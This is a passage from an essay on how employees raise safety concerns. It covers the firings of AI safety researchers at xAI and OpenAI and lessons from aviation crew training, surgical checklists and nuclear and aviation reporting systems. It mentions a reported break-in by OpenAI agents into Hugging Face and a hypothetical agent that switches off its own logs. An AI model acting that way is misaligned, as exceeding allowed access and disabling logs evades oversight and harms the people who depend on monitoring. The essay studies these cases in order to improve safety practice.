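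xAI and SpaceX did not immediately respond when reporters asked about the lawsuit. eWeek's *xAI Fired Engineer Who Raised Grok Safety Concerns* noted in June that no court had tested the claims, and no ruling on them seems to have followed. Ba had left xAI in February 2026. xAI has a written policy on whistleblower protection, but whether it helped anyone in Kim's position is unknown.

In February 2026 The Verge quoted two other former xAI employees. One called safety "a dead org" there, and the other said Musk wanted Grok to be less restrained because he saw safety as a kind of censorship. The second account fits poorly with Kim's, in which Musk gave safety instructions and Ba ignored them. Musk may have wanted testing for weapons risks but fewer limits on what Grok says, or one of the accounts may be wrong. The Verge did not name its sources, so readers cannot check what they were in a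 position to see.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

In early October 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had fired Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, the three safety researchers whose letter to its safety committees described frightened former colleagues. All three had posted regularly about AI safety in the weeks before, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026). Korbak and Balesni had also worked on OpenAI's investigation of how its agents broke into Hugging Face. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the nonprofit evaluator that OpenAI had asked to investigate independently.

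Each of them gave a different account of the reason. The accounts come from Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026) and NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

| Researcher | Reason OpenAI gave, according to the researcher | The researcher's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job |
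| Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety groups | He never shared the company's intellectual property |
| Wang | Opening an executive's email | OpenAI gave her access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked |

Korbak said OpenAI gave him its reason only verbally and didn't specify what he had said or when. In their letter, Korbak and colleagues added that Wang had clicked on a sensitive email by accident and told the executive within minutes. They also denied leaking information to the press about a new model design that would be harder to monitor. They argued that a leak would have damaged their own efforts to get AI companies to agree on limits for such designs.

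OpenAI told NPR that all three researchers had broken its information policies more than once, and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. An unnamed research leader wrote in an internal memo, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." The same leader "strongly" agreed with the researchers' safety recommendations, which included keeping outside evaluators inside the company.

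Further details came out at the end of the month. OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found that they had turned on disappearing messages in Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at the safety organization Redwood Research (Constantin, 2026). *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* also covers a letter to Altman in which 20 House Democrats called the three "apparent whistleblowers" and asked whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups. Sutskever's memo to the board had also disappeared. Disappearing messages can hide a leak, but many people use them out of ordinary caution.

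"Whistleblower" may not be the right word. Korbak describes himself as an employee doing an assigned job, and none of the three has publicly attributed the dismissals to one specific warning. They claim more broadly that OpenAI punished them for being outspoken or for working closely with outsiders.

#### Warnings that executives reportedly set aside

The House Democrats also raised an episode closer to the invented lab's problem. Citing The New York Times, they wrote that two OpenAI employees had warned executives, months before the Hugging Face break-in, that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives reportedly replied that testing had to move quickly so the models could ship on time.

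If the report is accurate, the concern failed at the fifth step, which didn't require anyone to lose a job. Colleagues who heard the answer would have learned that such warnings were futile.

In late October, OpenAI said that its new monitors, run on a replay of the incident, flagged the break-in more than 30 hours ahead. This suggests that better monitoring might have prevented it, but OpenAI already knew what the attack looked like when it built these monitors. Monitors built without that knowledge would probably have done worse.

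#### Why outsiders find such cases hard to judge

A company can use a real breach of its rules as a pretext for firing a critic. If many employees break an information policy and the company fires only the critics, it can cite a real violation in each case, but it has still punished them for speaking. To detect this, an outsider needs to know how the company treated other people who did the same thing.

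Suppose 40 employees broke the same rule during the year, and the company fired three of them, all outspoken about safety. If only 8 of the 40 were outspoken, a company choosing at random would pick three outspoken people about 0.6 percent of the time, so chance would be a poor explanation. If 30 were outspoken, it would happen 41 percent of the time, and the firings would be weak evidence that the company targeted outspoken people. A high share is quite possible, because people whose job involves talking to outside safety groups have more opinions about safety and more chances to mishandle information. Outsiders don't know how many OpenAI employees broke the rule or how many of those were outspoken. The breaches may also have differed in seriousness, which would make even the right numbers hard to interpret.

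Neither side has much reason to publish the missing facts. A company that describes a leak in detail may reveal the secret again or invite a lawsuit, and it may reasonably want to protect the people it fired. A dismissed employee will naturally emphasize the concerns rather than the violations, and may be unable to publish internal messages that would help. A court can order both sides to produce documents, so the public may eventually learn more from Kim's lawsuit than it has from the competing statements about OpenAI.

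At a lab of 15 the comparison is usually impossible. Perhaps nobody else broke the rule, or nobody else held the same job. The founder could point to a real fault in the researcher's work and believe it was the reason for firing her, even though a more agreeable colleague would have received only a reminder for the same fault. Her former colleagues would not know whether she was fired for the fault or for speaking up, and the founder might not know either.

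### Leaving instead of objecting

An employee who expects to be punished or ignored can leave, and a senior one can start a competitor. Seven former OpenAI leaders founded Anthropic in 2021. One of them, Dario Amodei, formerly OpenAI's vice president of research, has since said that arguing with someone else's vision is unproductive, and that it is better to leave with people you trust and pursue your own. In Hirschman's terms, the group chose exit over more voice, although their senior posts almost certainly gave them opportunities to object.

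Their exit eventually influenced OpenAI from outside. In September 2026 Altman said OpenAI would follow Anthropic in giving outside evaluators more access, NPR reported. A competitor can show that a safety practice is workable, which years of internal argument may fail to do. But founding Anthropic added another strong competitor to the race, and leaders at each company can now cite the other as a reason not to slow down. Most employees could not start a competitor, because few can raise the money to build a lab.

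#### What a resignation tells other people

People who resigned publicly from 2024 on differed greatly in how much they revealed. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's team for controlling future superhuman AI, resigned in May 2024. He wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", that his team had struggled to get computing power, and that he had been disagreeing with the company's leaders for some time. Outsiders could therefore tell that he had raised his concerns internally before he left.

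Sutskever left the same week with a friendly message, saying he was confident that OpenAI would build AGI that was safe and beneficial. The message gave no hint of what was in the 52-page memo. He may have been sincere in both, since he could distrust Altman and still have faith in his colleagues. Still, a gracious farewell is very weak evidence that someone had no concerns.

Anthropic has had public departures too. NPR reports that a researcher resigned from the company in 2026 partly because of the Hugging Face break-in, and that the researcher's warnings about where AI was heading drew attention from lawmakers. Since the break-in happened at another company, the resignation was more a warning about the industry than a complaint about Anthropic.

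#### Whether leaving helps those who stay

In the previous section's example, ten people all want to delay a launch. If the boldest leaves quietly, the other nine say nothing. If the boldest tells colleagues why before leaving, they may count that as the first objection. In that case the second person speaks, then the third, and so on until the founder has heard from all nine.

Explaining a departure can therefore achieve more than leaving silently, but only if people who share the doubt are still there to respond. Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI employee who had refused to sign its exit agreement, estimated that by August 2024 about half of the roughly 30 people working on the long-term safety of AGI had left the company. He told Fortune that they had given up individually, not in a coordinated protest. This is one former insider's estimate, and it doesn't show whether new hires later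 replaced them. Several public explanations of what was wrong had come out, but if his estimate is roughly right, OpenAI had lost many of the people best able to act on them.

Staying is also risky. Suppose the researcher objects to five launches over the next few years, with the same 20 percent chance of success and 15 percent chance of punishment each time. If the outcomes are independent, she has a 67 percent chance of changing at least one decision and a 56 percent chance of being punished at least once. The founder may also fire her after the first objection, which would end the series. Whether she should stay depends on how much she values those decisions and what else she could do, and a reasonable person could choose either way.

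Her lab would lose more from her departure than a large company would, because nobody else runs the tests. If she explains her reasons to all of her colleagues before leaving, at least one of them may start reading the logs. Telling only the founder would repeat the concern to someone who has already heard it, and she couldn't raise it again after she left.

### When dissent is public at large labs

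Employees of the largest AI companies now disagree with their employers openly. Korbak and colleagues write that 394 OpenAI employees signed the July 2026 petition for slower development of the most advanced AI. A signer can see hundreds of other names, and the company would find it very hard to punish them all. If someone does lose their job, reporters and even members of Congress will ask why.

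A dispute at a 15-person lab is unlikely to attract any of this attention, so a lack of news coverage doesn't show that the lab's staff have fewer worries. The researcher could sign an industry-wide petition alongside hundreds of strangers, which would show her colleagues that she has doubts about the speed of AI development. But the petition would do little to affect next week's launch, and the founder would still notice her name on it.

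Public disputes also affect what employees at small labs expect from their own founders. People in AI change jobs often and know one another, so an engineer who has never seen a founder respond to a concern may judge the risk of speaking up by the firings at OpenAI. She will hear about those firings but not about the many times a manager there listened, thanked someone and fixed the problem. She may then say nothing to a founder who would have listened, unless that founder has already given her reason to expect a good response.

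Staff at a tiny lab have one advantage over OpenAI's 394 signers. Five objectors would be more than a third of the hypothetical lab's 14 employees, and the founder would struggle to launch or raise money without them. But they can use that leverage only if one of them is willing to speak first after seeing how the founder treated the last person who objected.

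## Training staff to challenge and leaders to listen

Airlines have spent more than 40 years teaching junior crew members to correct their superiors in time. Shipping companies and hospitals later adopted these methods, and hospitals could sometimes measure whether patients did better. A course won't make people forget that a colleague was fired, but it might help someone who is willing to speak up state a concern directly instead of only hinting at it.

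### United Airlines flight 173

On the evening of December 28, 1978, a United Airlines DC-8 with 189 people aboard was approaching Portland, Oregon, when its landing gear dropped with a loud thump. The cockpit light that should have confirmed the gear was locked did not come on. The captain circled near the airport while the crew checked the gear and the flight attendants prepared the passengers for a rough landing. After about an hour, the plane ran out of fuel and crashed in a suburb, killing ten people.

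The cockpit recording in the NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Report United Airlines, Inc., McDonnell-Douglas DC-8-61, Portland, Oregon* (1979) shows that the crew had mentioned fuel many times. With about 5,000 pounds left, the captain planned to land in 15 minutes with 3,000 or 4,000 pounds remaining. The flight engineer replied, "Not enough", and said that 15 minutes would "really run us low on fuel here". The plane was burning about 220 pounds a minute, so it would have about 1,700 pounds left after 15 minutes and none after 23. Nobody gave the captain either figure. The flight engineer then filled in the landing card for 3,000 pounds.

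Later he reported "about three on the fuel and that's it". The captain said okay and began explaining what to do if the gear collapsed on landing. When the first officer warned that they were losing an engine, the captain had to ask why twice before he got the answer, "Fuel."

The NTSB, the US agency that investigates air crashes, listed the captain's inattention first among the causes. It also found that the other two had either not fully grasped how little fuel was left or failed to get their concern across. The first officer had made only "subtle comments" until an engine failed. The concern may therefore have stopped at the second step of the path, judging the problem worth raising, or at the third, speaking. Under United's manual, crew members already had to tell the captain immediately if they noticed a departure from safe practices, so a written duty to speak was not enough.

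### How crew resource management works

The NTSB recommended that airlines teach captains to involve their crews in decisions and teach everyone else in the cockpit to be assertive. United started the first comprehensive program in 1981. The training became known as crew resource management (CRM). By 1998, when the FAA, the US aviation regulator, issued its guidance *Crew Resource Management Training*, airlines had to give it to all their pilots.

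The training starts with the captain. According to the FAA's *Crew Resource Management Training* (2004), in a good preflight briefing the captain invites questions, answers them directly without interrupting or rushing, and explains how the crew will handle departures from standard procedures. Crews agree on "bottom lines" for safety, and the airline promises in its manuals that nobody will suffer for appropriately questioning another pilot's decision.

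Other crew members learn that their duty is to keep stating their information until the matter is clearly resolved, not just to mention it once. The crew practices this together in a flight simulator, with everyone in their normal role, and then watches a video of the session. The FAA suggests erasing the recordings afterwards so that people will be candid. It also warns that attitudes tend to slip back if airlines don't repeat the training.

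Some courses teach a series of increasingly forceful phrases for raising concerns. One version, PACE, stands for probe, alert, challenge and emergency. The Maritime Safety Innovation Lab's *Captain, I have a concern…* (2018) illustrates the first step with an incident on a ship in a winding channel. The channel curved to port, but the pilot ordered the rudder to starboard. A junior officer asked him why, and the pilot looked out of the window, corrected the order and thanked him.

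The wording below is invented, and nobody said these things on flight 173.

| Step | On flight 173 | In the hypothetical lab |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | "How long will 5,000 pounds last?" | "Do we know why the log went off in six runs?" |
| Alert | "We run dry in 23 minutes." | "If it happens after launch, we won't know what the agent did." |
| Challenge | "We need to turn for the airport now." | "We need to hold the launch until we know the cause." |
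| Emergency | "I'm turning in and declaring an emergency." | ? |

The first officer on flight 173 was flying the plane and could have turned it toward the runway himself, but the researcher has no equivalent option. In medicine, the "two-challenge rule" covers what staff should do after a team leader ignores them. AHRQ's *Tool*, training material from a US government health agency, directs them to a supervisor and then further up the chain of command, which at the lab ends with the founder. It also makes the person they challenged responsible for acknowledging the concern, and says anyone should be able to "stop the line" over an essential safety breach.

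#### Hints and commands

Junior pilots tend to hint when a captain makes a mistake. In *Cultural Variability in Crew Discourse*, Fischer gave 157 male pilots from three US airlines eight written situations in which the other pilot was making a mistake, and asked what they would say. Captains mostly gave commands, while first officers mostly hinted, for instance by remarking that a storm on the radar looked mean. Hints remained the first officers' most common choice even when the risk was high. In high-risk situations they were also less direct about mistakes that would embarrass the captain badly. A smaller comparison with women pilots suggested that rank mattered more than gender.

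Fischer then asked 63 pilots to rate different ways of correcting a mistake. They preferred statements of shared obligation, such as "I think we need to deviate right about now", to commands, and gave higher ratings when the speaker included a reason. They also rated hints as effective, but they were calmly reading a page, and the captain of flight 173 heard several hints without acting on them. The researcher could reasonably use the preferred form and tell the founder "I think we need two more weeks, because the agent is switching off its log".

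### Does the training prevent accidents?

Reviewers of CRM training usually ask whether trainees liked the course, learned from it and behaved differently afterwards, and whether safety improved. The evidence of benefit gets weaker in that order.

*Team training in the skies* (Salas, Burke and colleagues, 2001) reviewed 58 published accounts from aviation and found that trainees generally liked the courses, learned from them and changed their behavior in the desired ways. *Does crew resource management training work?* (2006) reviewed 28 accounts that also covered medicine, shipping, offshore oil and nuclear power. Trainees were still positive, but the results for learning and behavior were mixed. Neither review could establish an effect on safety. *Crew resource management training effectiveness* (O'Connor, Campbell and colleagues, 2008) pooled the 16 studies that met its criteria and found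 large effects on attitudes and behavior and a medium effect on knowledge.

Accident rates are hard to use as evidence that training works because fatal crashes are rare. Suppose an airline that hasn't trained its crews flies 500,000 flights a year and averages one fatal accident per 2 million flights. The expected number of fatal accidents in ten years is 2.5, but there is a 29 percent chance of one or none. An airline that halved its risk through training might have the same record.

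Data from a whole country would solve this problem, but they would not separate the effect of crew resource management (CRM) training from that of other safety changes. A coalition of US government and industry groups set out in 1997 to cut the airline accident rate by 80 percent in ten years, and by its own count the risk of dying on a US commercial flight fell by 83 percent between 1998 and 2008. Over the same period, airlines also installed better systems to warn pilots of high ground and improved their standard procedures. Every airline had to provide CRM, so there was no untrained group for comparison.

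Individual flights show that the training can help and that it can fail. In 1989, an engine failure on United flight 232 disabled the plane's normal flight controls. Captain Al Haynes said the crew would not have reached the airport in Sioux City, Iowa, if he had not let everyone contribute, and 184 of the 296 people aboard survived. In 2009, a cargo plane approached Lubbock, Texas, in icy weather with its wing flaps stuck unevenly. Procedures required the pilots to abandon the landing, but when the first officer asked the captain whether she should, he said no. The plane crashed short of the runway, though both pilots survived. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the first officer told investigators that she had wanted to abandon the landing but had asked instead of saying so to avoid "stepping on toes".

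The first officer had 2,109 hours of flying experience, while the captain had 13,935 and a reputation as a "guru". Her crew resource management training had not included role-play on being assertive. The NTSB recommended adding it, reasoning that a lecture can't give people practice at speaking up.

### Checklists in the operating room

Hospitals offer better evidence on results because deaths after surgery are much more common than plane crashes. The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items, which the team goes through aloud before anesthesia, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the room. Some items concern physical tasks, such as giving antibiotics in time. Others have team members introduce themselves by name and role, and have the surgeon, anesthesiologist and nurses each say what worries them about the case.

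Haynes and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population*, followed about 7,700 patients at eight hospitals in eight countries, roughly half before the hospitals introduced the checklist and half after. The death rate fell from 1.5 percent to 0.8 percent, and the rate of major complications fell from 11 percent to 7 percent.

Nearly all hospitals in Ontario then adopted a checklist, which allowed a much larger test. Urbach and colleagues (2014), in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, compared more than 200,000 operations at 101 hospitals in the three months before and the three months after each hospital adopted it. The death rate went from 0.71 percent to 0.65 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The result is statistically compatible with anything from a fall of about a fifth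 to a slight rise, but not with anything close to the halving in the first study.

Researchers have offered several explanations for the difference:

- Ontario's teams may have ticked the boxes without having the conversations. Hospitals reported using the checklist in nearly every operation, but nobody independently watched how they used it.
- The eight hospitals in the first study had local leaders and researchers helping staff adopt the checklist, while Ontario's hospitals had no required team training.
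- Ontario started with a lower death rate, so the checklist had fewer deaths to prevent.
- The first study had no comparison hospitals, so other changes may have caused some of the improvement.

Later studies give some support to the view that how a hospital introduces a checklist matters. Haugen and colleagues (2015) introduced a checklist at two Norwegian hospitals, one surgical specialty at a time, in random order. Complications fell from 19.9 percent to 11.5 percent, but the overall fall in deaths was not statistically significant. Neily and colleagues (2010) studied a program for US veterans' hospitals that combined checklists with CRM-style training, in which staff practiced challenging one another. Surgical deaths fell by 18 percent over a year at 74 trained hospitals and by 7 percent at 34 still waiting for training. The hospitals were not randomly assigned, so those that trained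 first may have differed in other ways.

None of these studies shows how much of the benefit came from people speaking up. A checklist that gets antibiotics to patients on time could save lives even if nobody contradicts a surgeon. A lab's launch checklist could work the same way, by requiring someone to look at the raw logs before anyone has to object.

### Courses in speaking up

Pian-Smith and colleagues (2009) tested whether a course makes people challenge others more. They put 40 trainee anesthesiologists through a simulated operation, taught them the two-challenge rule while discussing how it had gone, and then ran a second simulation. The trainees challenged senior doctors more often and more skillfully the second time. But the study had no comparison group, and by the second simulation the trainees knew what the instructors were looking for.

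In a stricter test, Raemer and colleagues randomly assigned 71 practicing anesthesiologists to take a speaking-up workshop either before or after a simulated case (*Improving Anesthesiologists' Ability to Speak Up in the Operating Room*, 2016). During the case, a surgeon, a nurse and another anesthesiologist each gave them a reason to object. Those who had already taken the workshop did not speak up significantly more than those who hadn't.

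The participants said they had been held back by uncertainty about the problem, respect for the other person's experience and the reaction they expected. A workshop on phrasing does little about any of these, and this one didn't change the surgeon. The participants were fully qualified and the surgeon did not employ them, so they probably had less to fear than a junior researcher facing a founder. But many had years of habit to overcome, and a new researcher might learn more easily.

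*A Meta-Analysis of the effectiveness of crew resource management training* (O'Dea, O'Connor and Keogh, 2014) pooled studies of CRM in acute medical care and found large effects on knowledge and behavior, but too little evidence to show an effect on patients. The effect on behavior is consistent with the Raemer result, because "behavior" in such studies includes many kinds of teamwork that don't involve challenging anyone.

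### Leaders who ask

A leader's behavior may be easier to change than a whole staff's, since there is only one person to persuade. In *Making It Safe*, Nembhard and Edmondson (2006) used the term "leader inclusiveness" for what leaders say and do to invite and appreciate others' contributions. They surveyed 1,440 staff in 23 newborn intensive care units. Doctors generally felt safer speaking up than nurses and other lower-status staff did, but rank mattered less in units with more inclusive leaders. The survey can't show whether such leaders made people feel safe or whether people who already felt safe rated their leaders higher.

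Barzallo Salazar and colleagues (2014) had 55 medical students assist in a simulated operation. The surgeon encouraged a randomly chosen group to speak up, discouraged the rest, and later made a planned mistake. Of the encouraged students, 82 percent spoke up, compared with 30 percent of the discouraged students. The study had no group with a neutral surgeon, so the difference may reflect the harm of discouragement more than the value of encouragement.

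Friedman and colleagues (2015) got a less encouraging result with 34 anesthesia trainees. Each trainee faced a simulated breathing emergency in which either a strict or an open supervisor made clearly wrong decisions. Trainees with the open supervisor challenged somewhat better, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance (*p* = .06), and both groups generally challenged poorly. With so few participants, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect.

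The benefit of asking for criticism may also fade. In *Taking Your Team Behind the Curtain*, Coutifaris and Grant (2022) randomly assigned some leaders to ask their teams for feedback and others to tell their teams about criticism they had already received. A year later, psychological safety was higher in the teams whose leaders had shared criticism, but not in those whose leaders had only asked for it. Interviews suggested that leaders who asked often became defensive or did nothing with the answers. A founder could share criticism by opening a meeting with "Last month two of you told me I'd rushed the security review, and you were right". The study measured how safe people felt, not whether they reported dangerous faults.

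### What pilots and surgeons have that a small lab lacks

According to the FAA, CRM is most effective when it is built around clear standard procedures. The Lubbock first officer could have pointed to a rule requiring the crew to abandon the landing. A small AI lab rarely has a rule for how many disabled logs are too many, so the researcher has to argue for a standard as well as for her conclusion.

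Pilots also find out quickly who was right. Flight 173's crew found out within half an hour, and trainees in a simulator can find out the same afternoon. But if the lab launches its agent and nothing visibly goes wrong for six months, the founder may conclude that the researcher was too nervous, even if the agent has been switching off its log all along.

A researcher at a small AI organization works for the same founder every day and needs the founder's reference to leave. A first officer depends less on the captain. The government issues the first officer's license, and the captain can't revoke it. At most large airlines promotion depends on seniority, and the two may not fly together again for months. Yet in a British survey of 249 airline pilots, cited by the Flight Safety Foundation, nearly 40 percent of first officers said they had more than once failed to tell a captain about a safety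 concern.

Airlines have to train crews to challenge captains and captains to listen, whether or not a particular captain likes it, and crew members can report problems through confidential systems outside the cockpit. No regulator makes a 15-person lab train its founder to listen, so the founder would have to choose the training. The founders who need it most may be the least likely to do so.

### A go/no-go round for 15 people

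The lab could still copy some of this with little effort. Before a rocket launch, NASA's flight director asks each controller in turn for a "go" or "no-go", so silence doesn't count as consent. It does when someone asks a room whether anyone disagrees, as a NASA manager did the night before the Challenger disaster. A small lab could run a written version of the launch poll in about 40 minutes.

| What the lab does | Evidence |
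|---|---|
| Before testing starts, everyone agrees on results that will stop the launch, such as any run with a disabled log that nobody can explain | Standard practice in aviation, but apparently not tested on its own |
| The founder asks for reasons to wait, and mentions a past criticism that was right | Tested in simulated surgery and in ordinary workplaces, with mostly positive results |
| Everyone writes "go" or "no-go" and their biggest worry, before any discussion | Apparently untested for safety concerns |
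| Someone other than the founder reads the answers aloud | Untested |
| The founder speaks last | Tested only in combination with other changes, on student teams |
| The founder decides, and writes a reason for overruling any "no-go" | Untested |

No study appears to have tried any of these at a small AI lab.

Writing could help combine facts that different people hold, such as the researcher's six runs and the engineer's news about administrator rights. If each of them independently had a 30 percent chance of speaking up in the meeting, the group would learn both facts only 9 percent of the time. If writing raised each chance to 70 percent, the group would learn both 49 percent of the time. It would be better still for the lab to ask them specific questions, such as "What has changed since the last test?"

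The closest evidence on speaking last is an experiment by Matie Flowers (1977), in which student teams worked on a difficult personnel problem. Some leaders gave their own solution at the start. Others encouraged everyone to contribute and held back their own solution until the team had spoken. Their teams suggested more solutions and used more of the available facts. Because these leaders both encouraged discussion and spoke later, the experiment doesn't show how much the order mattered. Inc. Arabia reports that Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, says he always speaks last because even strong-willed colleagues start to doubt themselves once they know his view, which is an example of a powerful founder using the practice but doesn't show that it works.

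A founder can also reveal an opinion without speaking. Kellogg Insight's *Boss, mute thyself* describes a boss who kept quiet in a meeting but looked uninterested until an adviser took the boss aside. It recommends having a trusted senior colleague facilitate and watch the leader's body language as well as words. In the invented lab, the founder has already promised investors a date, so everyone knows the answer the founder wants. The round would work better if it were held before the founder makes that promise.

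This doesn't have to give 14 people a veto, though the founder may worry that it will. CRM leaves the captain in command, and a founder can overrule a mistaken "no-go" in one written sentence. The lab could go further and require a second person's agreement to launch, but that would change who holds power, not just how meetings are run. Written objections also carry risks, because they show the founder exactly who objected, and a lawyer may advise against creating a document that would look bad in court after an accident. But the same document could protect the researcher if the founder later claimed that she had never raised the problem.

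After 20 launches at which everyone wrote "go", the round could become a formality, like a checklist that a surgical team ticks without talking. The lab could check for this with something like an airline's simulator session. The founder would tell staff that sometime in the next few months, the test results for a practice launch would include a serious planted fault. If several people saw the fault and nobody wrote it down, the founder would know that the round wasn't working, and could privately ask each of them why they hadn't recorded it.

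## Reporting channels outside the chain of command

A go/no-go round puts the researcher's objection in front of the founder, who still decides what to do about it. Aviation, nuclear power and finance also give employees someone else to tell. Five features seem to make such a channel work:

- The recipient doesn't answer to the person whose decision is in question.
- The recipient can keep the reporter's identity from that person.
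- Reporting brings some protection from punishment, but not for serious misconduct.
- Reporters find out what happened to their reports.
- Somebody who gets the information can order a change, or at least make it costly to refuse one.

Few channels have all five, and a 15-person lab would struggle with the second in particular.

### The Aviation Safety Reporting System

On December 1, 1974, TWA Flight 514 descended too early on its approach to Dulles Airport, near Washington, and hit a mountain, killing everyone aboard. Its crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same accident at the same place. They described the incident to United's new internal reporting program, which warned United's pilots, but no system existed for warning other airlines, according to NASA's *ASRS*, a history and defense of the reporting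 system that followed.

The FAA set up a national incident reporting scheme in May 1975. The agency promised not to use reports against the people who sent them and offered a limited waiver of disciplinary action. Reynard's *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data* explains that pilots were still wary because the agency asking for their mistakes could also punish them. A founder who promises not to hold a concern against the person who raises it has much the same problem.

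The FAA therefore asked NASA, which does research and has no power over pilots' licenses, to receive the reports instead. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened on April 15, 1976. The FAA still funds it but agreed not to ask NASA who sent a report.

#### What happens to a report

NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* and Reynard's account describe the process.

1. A pilot, controller, mechanic or cabin crew member files a report online or by post. The reporter's name and contact details go on a separate part of the form, the identification strip.
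2. Two analysts read the report within five working days. If it describes a crime or an accident, NASA passes it to the authorities with the name attached, and the reporter loses the usual protection.
3. An analyst may telephone the reporter to clear up details.
4. Staff return the strip to the reporter as proof of filing. They also remove the names of people and companies and anything that identifies the aircraft.
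5. Reports that analysts select for fuller study go into a public database without those details, and NASA destroys the originals.

The system is confidential, not anonymous, because NASA knows at first who the reporter is. That makes the telephone call possible.

Reporters have two kinds of protection. The FAA can't use a report to penalize its author, except in cases involving crimes or accidents. If the FAA learns of a violation another way, such as from radar, it can still record the violation, but it waives the fine or license suspension for a pilot who reported to NASA within ten days. The waiver applies only if the violation was unintentional and the pilot had no other in the previous five years. The FAA tightened the waiver in 1979 after a dispute over whether it should exist. Reynard thought a reporting system might work without the waiver, but not without the ban on using reports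 against the people who file them.

People also report for reasons other than the waiver. About 42 percent of reports involve no broken rule, according to the pilots' association AOPA. Reynard believed people would stop reporting if they saw no results, so NASA sent each reporter a letter of thanks and the latest issue of its safety newsletter along with the returned strip.

#### How much it receives, and what it can change

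ASRS received about 400 reports a month in its early days and 8,841 a month in 2023. It averaged 11,000 a month in the first part of 2025, according to ACSF's *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2025).

Most of these reports now reach NASA through airlines. In its *Supporting Statement*, a 2025 filing, NASA expected about 126,000 aviation reports a year, with airlines forwarding 107,100 of them (85 percent) from their own programs. So pilots do report to their employers in large numbers. But airline programs generally rest on an agreement between the airline, the pilots' union and the FAA, and a small AI lab has neither a union nor a regulator to sign one. NASA also warns that a company running its own system may be tempted to suppress findings that make it look bad.

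NASA cannot correct the hazards reported to it, so it alerts organizations that can. Billings reported that in the system's first quarter, NASA issued 130 alerts and received 108 responses, 70 of which indicated that action was under way. After one alert in 2023, Los Angeles airport agreed to enlarge and move a painted X so that pilots would not mistake a closed area for an active one. By the end of that year, NASA had issued 7,436 alerts from about 2.07 million reports, or about one for every 278 reports.

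These numbers show that people use the system and that some reports lead to repairs, but not how many crashes it has prevented. NASA cautions that voluntary reports are not a representative sample of what goes wrong, so a rise in reports could mean more danger or more trust in the system.

Through an AI version of the aviation reporting system, every developer could learn that some agents switch off their own logs. That might have helped another lab, as a shared warning might have helped TWA. It would help the hypothetical researcher less, because her founder would still know who had run the tests. The FAA's waiver protects pilots from the government, so a similar one would not address her fear of her employer.

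A closer model is the Confidential Close Call Reporting System, which NASA runs for railroads. Participating railroads sign agreements with their regulator, and people who report are protected from action by their employer, among other things. A founder could sign a similar agreement, but someone outside the lab would need the power to enforce it.

### Nuclear power

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses US reactors, can act on the concerns it receives. Anyone can send it an allegation, which it defines as an unverified claim of impropriety or inadequacy. NRC's *Allegation Program Annual Trends Report* counts 261 allegations in 2024. The agency substantiated 18 percent of the reactor allegations it closed that year. An unsubstantiated allegation may still be honest, since a worker can notice something odd and be wrong about its cause.

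Workers' most common complaint was discrimination, meaning punishment for raising a concern. By the end of April 2025, the NRC had not substantiated any of the discrimination concerns raised in 2024, though most of those with enough initial evidence to warrant investigation were still open. In 83 percent of the few that had closed, the worker withdrew the complaint before the NRC reached a conclusion. A right to complain about retaliation may therefore do little for someone who needs a result quickly.

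The NRC also treats allegations as evidence about the workplace. A large number from one site can mean that staff don't trust their managers with bad news. In 2024 the NRC looked more closely at two plants for this reason, and it confirmed that operations staff at one of them, Saint Lucie in Florida, felt discouraged from raising concerns.

#### When the regulator's own staff disagree

NRC employees can formally object to a decision by filing a "non-concurrence" while it is still in draft, or a "differing professional opinion" once the agency has settled its position. The aims of the program for handling these objections, as revised by NRC (2004), included impartial review by knowledgeable people, protection from retaliation, and recognition for employees whose objections made a significant contribution.

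NRC staff use the two routes at most about ten times a year, among thousands of decisions. The routes have also been slow. A non-concurrence historically took 59 business days, and the target for a differing opinion was 135, which the NRC did not always meet. In March 2026 it cut the targets to 11 to 15 days for a non-concurrence and 11 to 21 days for a differing opinion (Nuclear News, *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program*, 2026). It now ranks objections by their importance to safety and frees reviewers from other work until they finish. Two trial cases averaged 7.5 business days.

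Faster answers should make objecting seem less futile. But the change also came from political pressure to speed up licensing, and a screening tool can wrongly rank an unfamiliar danger as minor. Mike King, the NRC's head of operations, said reviews would be just as thorough, but two trials are too few to show this.

A small lab could adopt a non-concurrence process, in which a researcher would attach a page of objections to the draft launch decision and the founder would have to answer it before signing. Finding an impartial reviewer would be harder, since at a lab of 15 nearly everyone has worked on the product or reports to the founder.

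#### Millstone's outside overseer

The Millstone nuclear plant in Connecticut had an internal program for safety concerns, but workers did not trust it. From 1991 on, the owner's own reviews repeatedly found that managers tended to punish employees who raised concerns. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission was receiving an average of 42 allegations a year about the plant. *Millstone ghosts emerge with new problems*, a retrospective in the local newspaper The Day, reports that the agency cracked down only after pressure from the media and politicians.

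All three reactors were out of operation by early 1996. That October, with NRC's *Order Requiring Independent, Third-Party Oversight* (1996), the agency told the owner to fix its treatment of employees before restarting any of them, and to hire an outside organization to check that it did. The conditions were strict:

- The NRC had to approve the overseer, none of whose members could have worked on the activities they would oversee.
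- The overseer could go anywhere on the site, review technical questions and investigate alleged harassment.
- It had to send its findings to the NRC and the company at the same time, so the company could not soften them first.
- The company had to respond to each recommendation.
- If a worker would not take a concern to the company or the NRC, the overseer had to accept it and pass it to the NRC, while limiting who else learned the worker's name.

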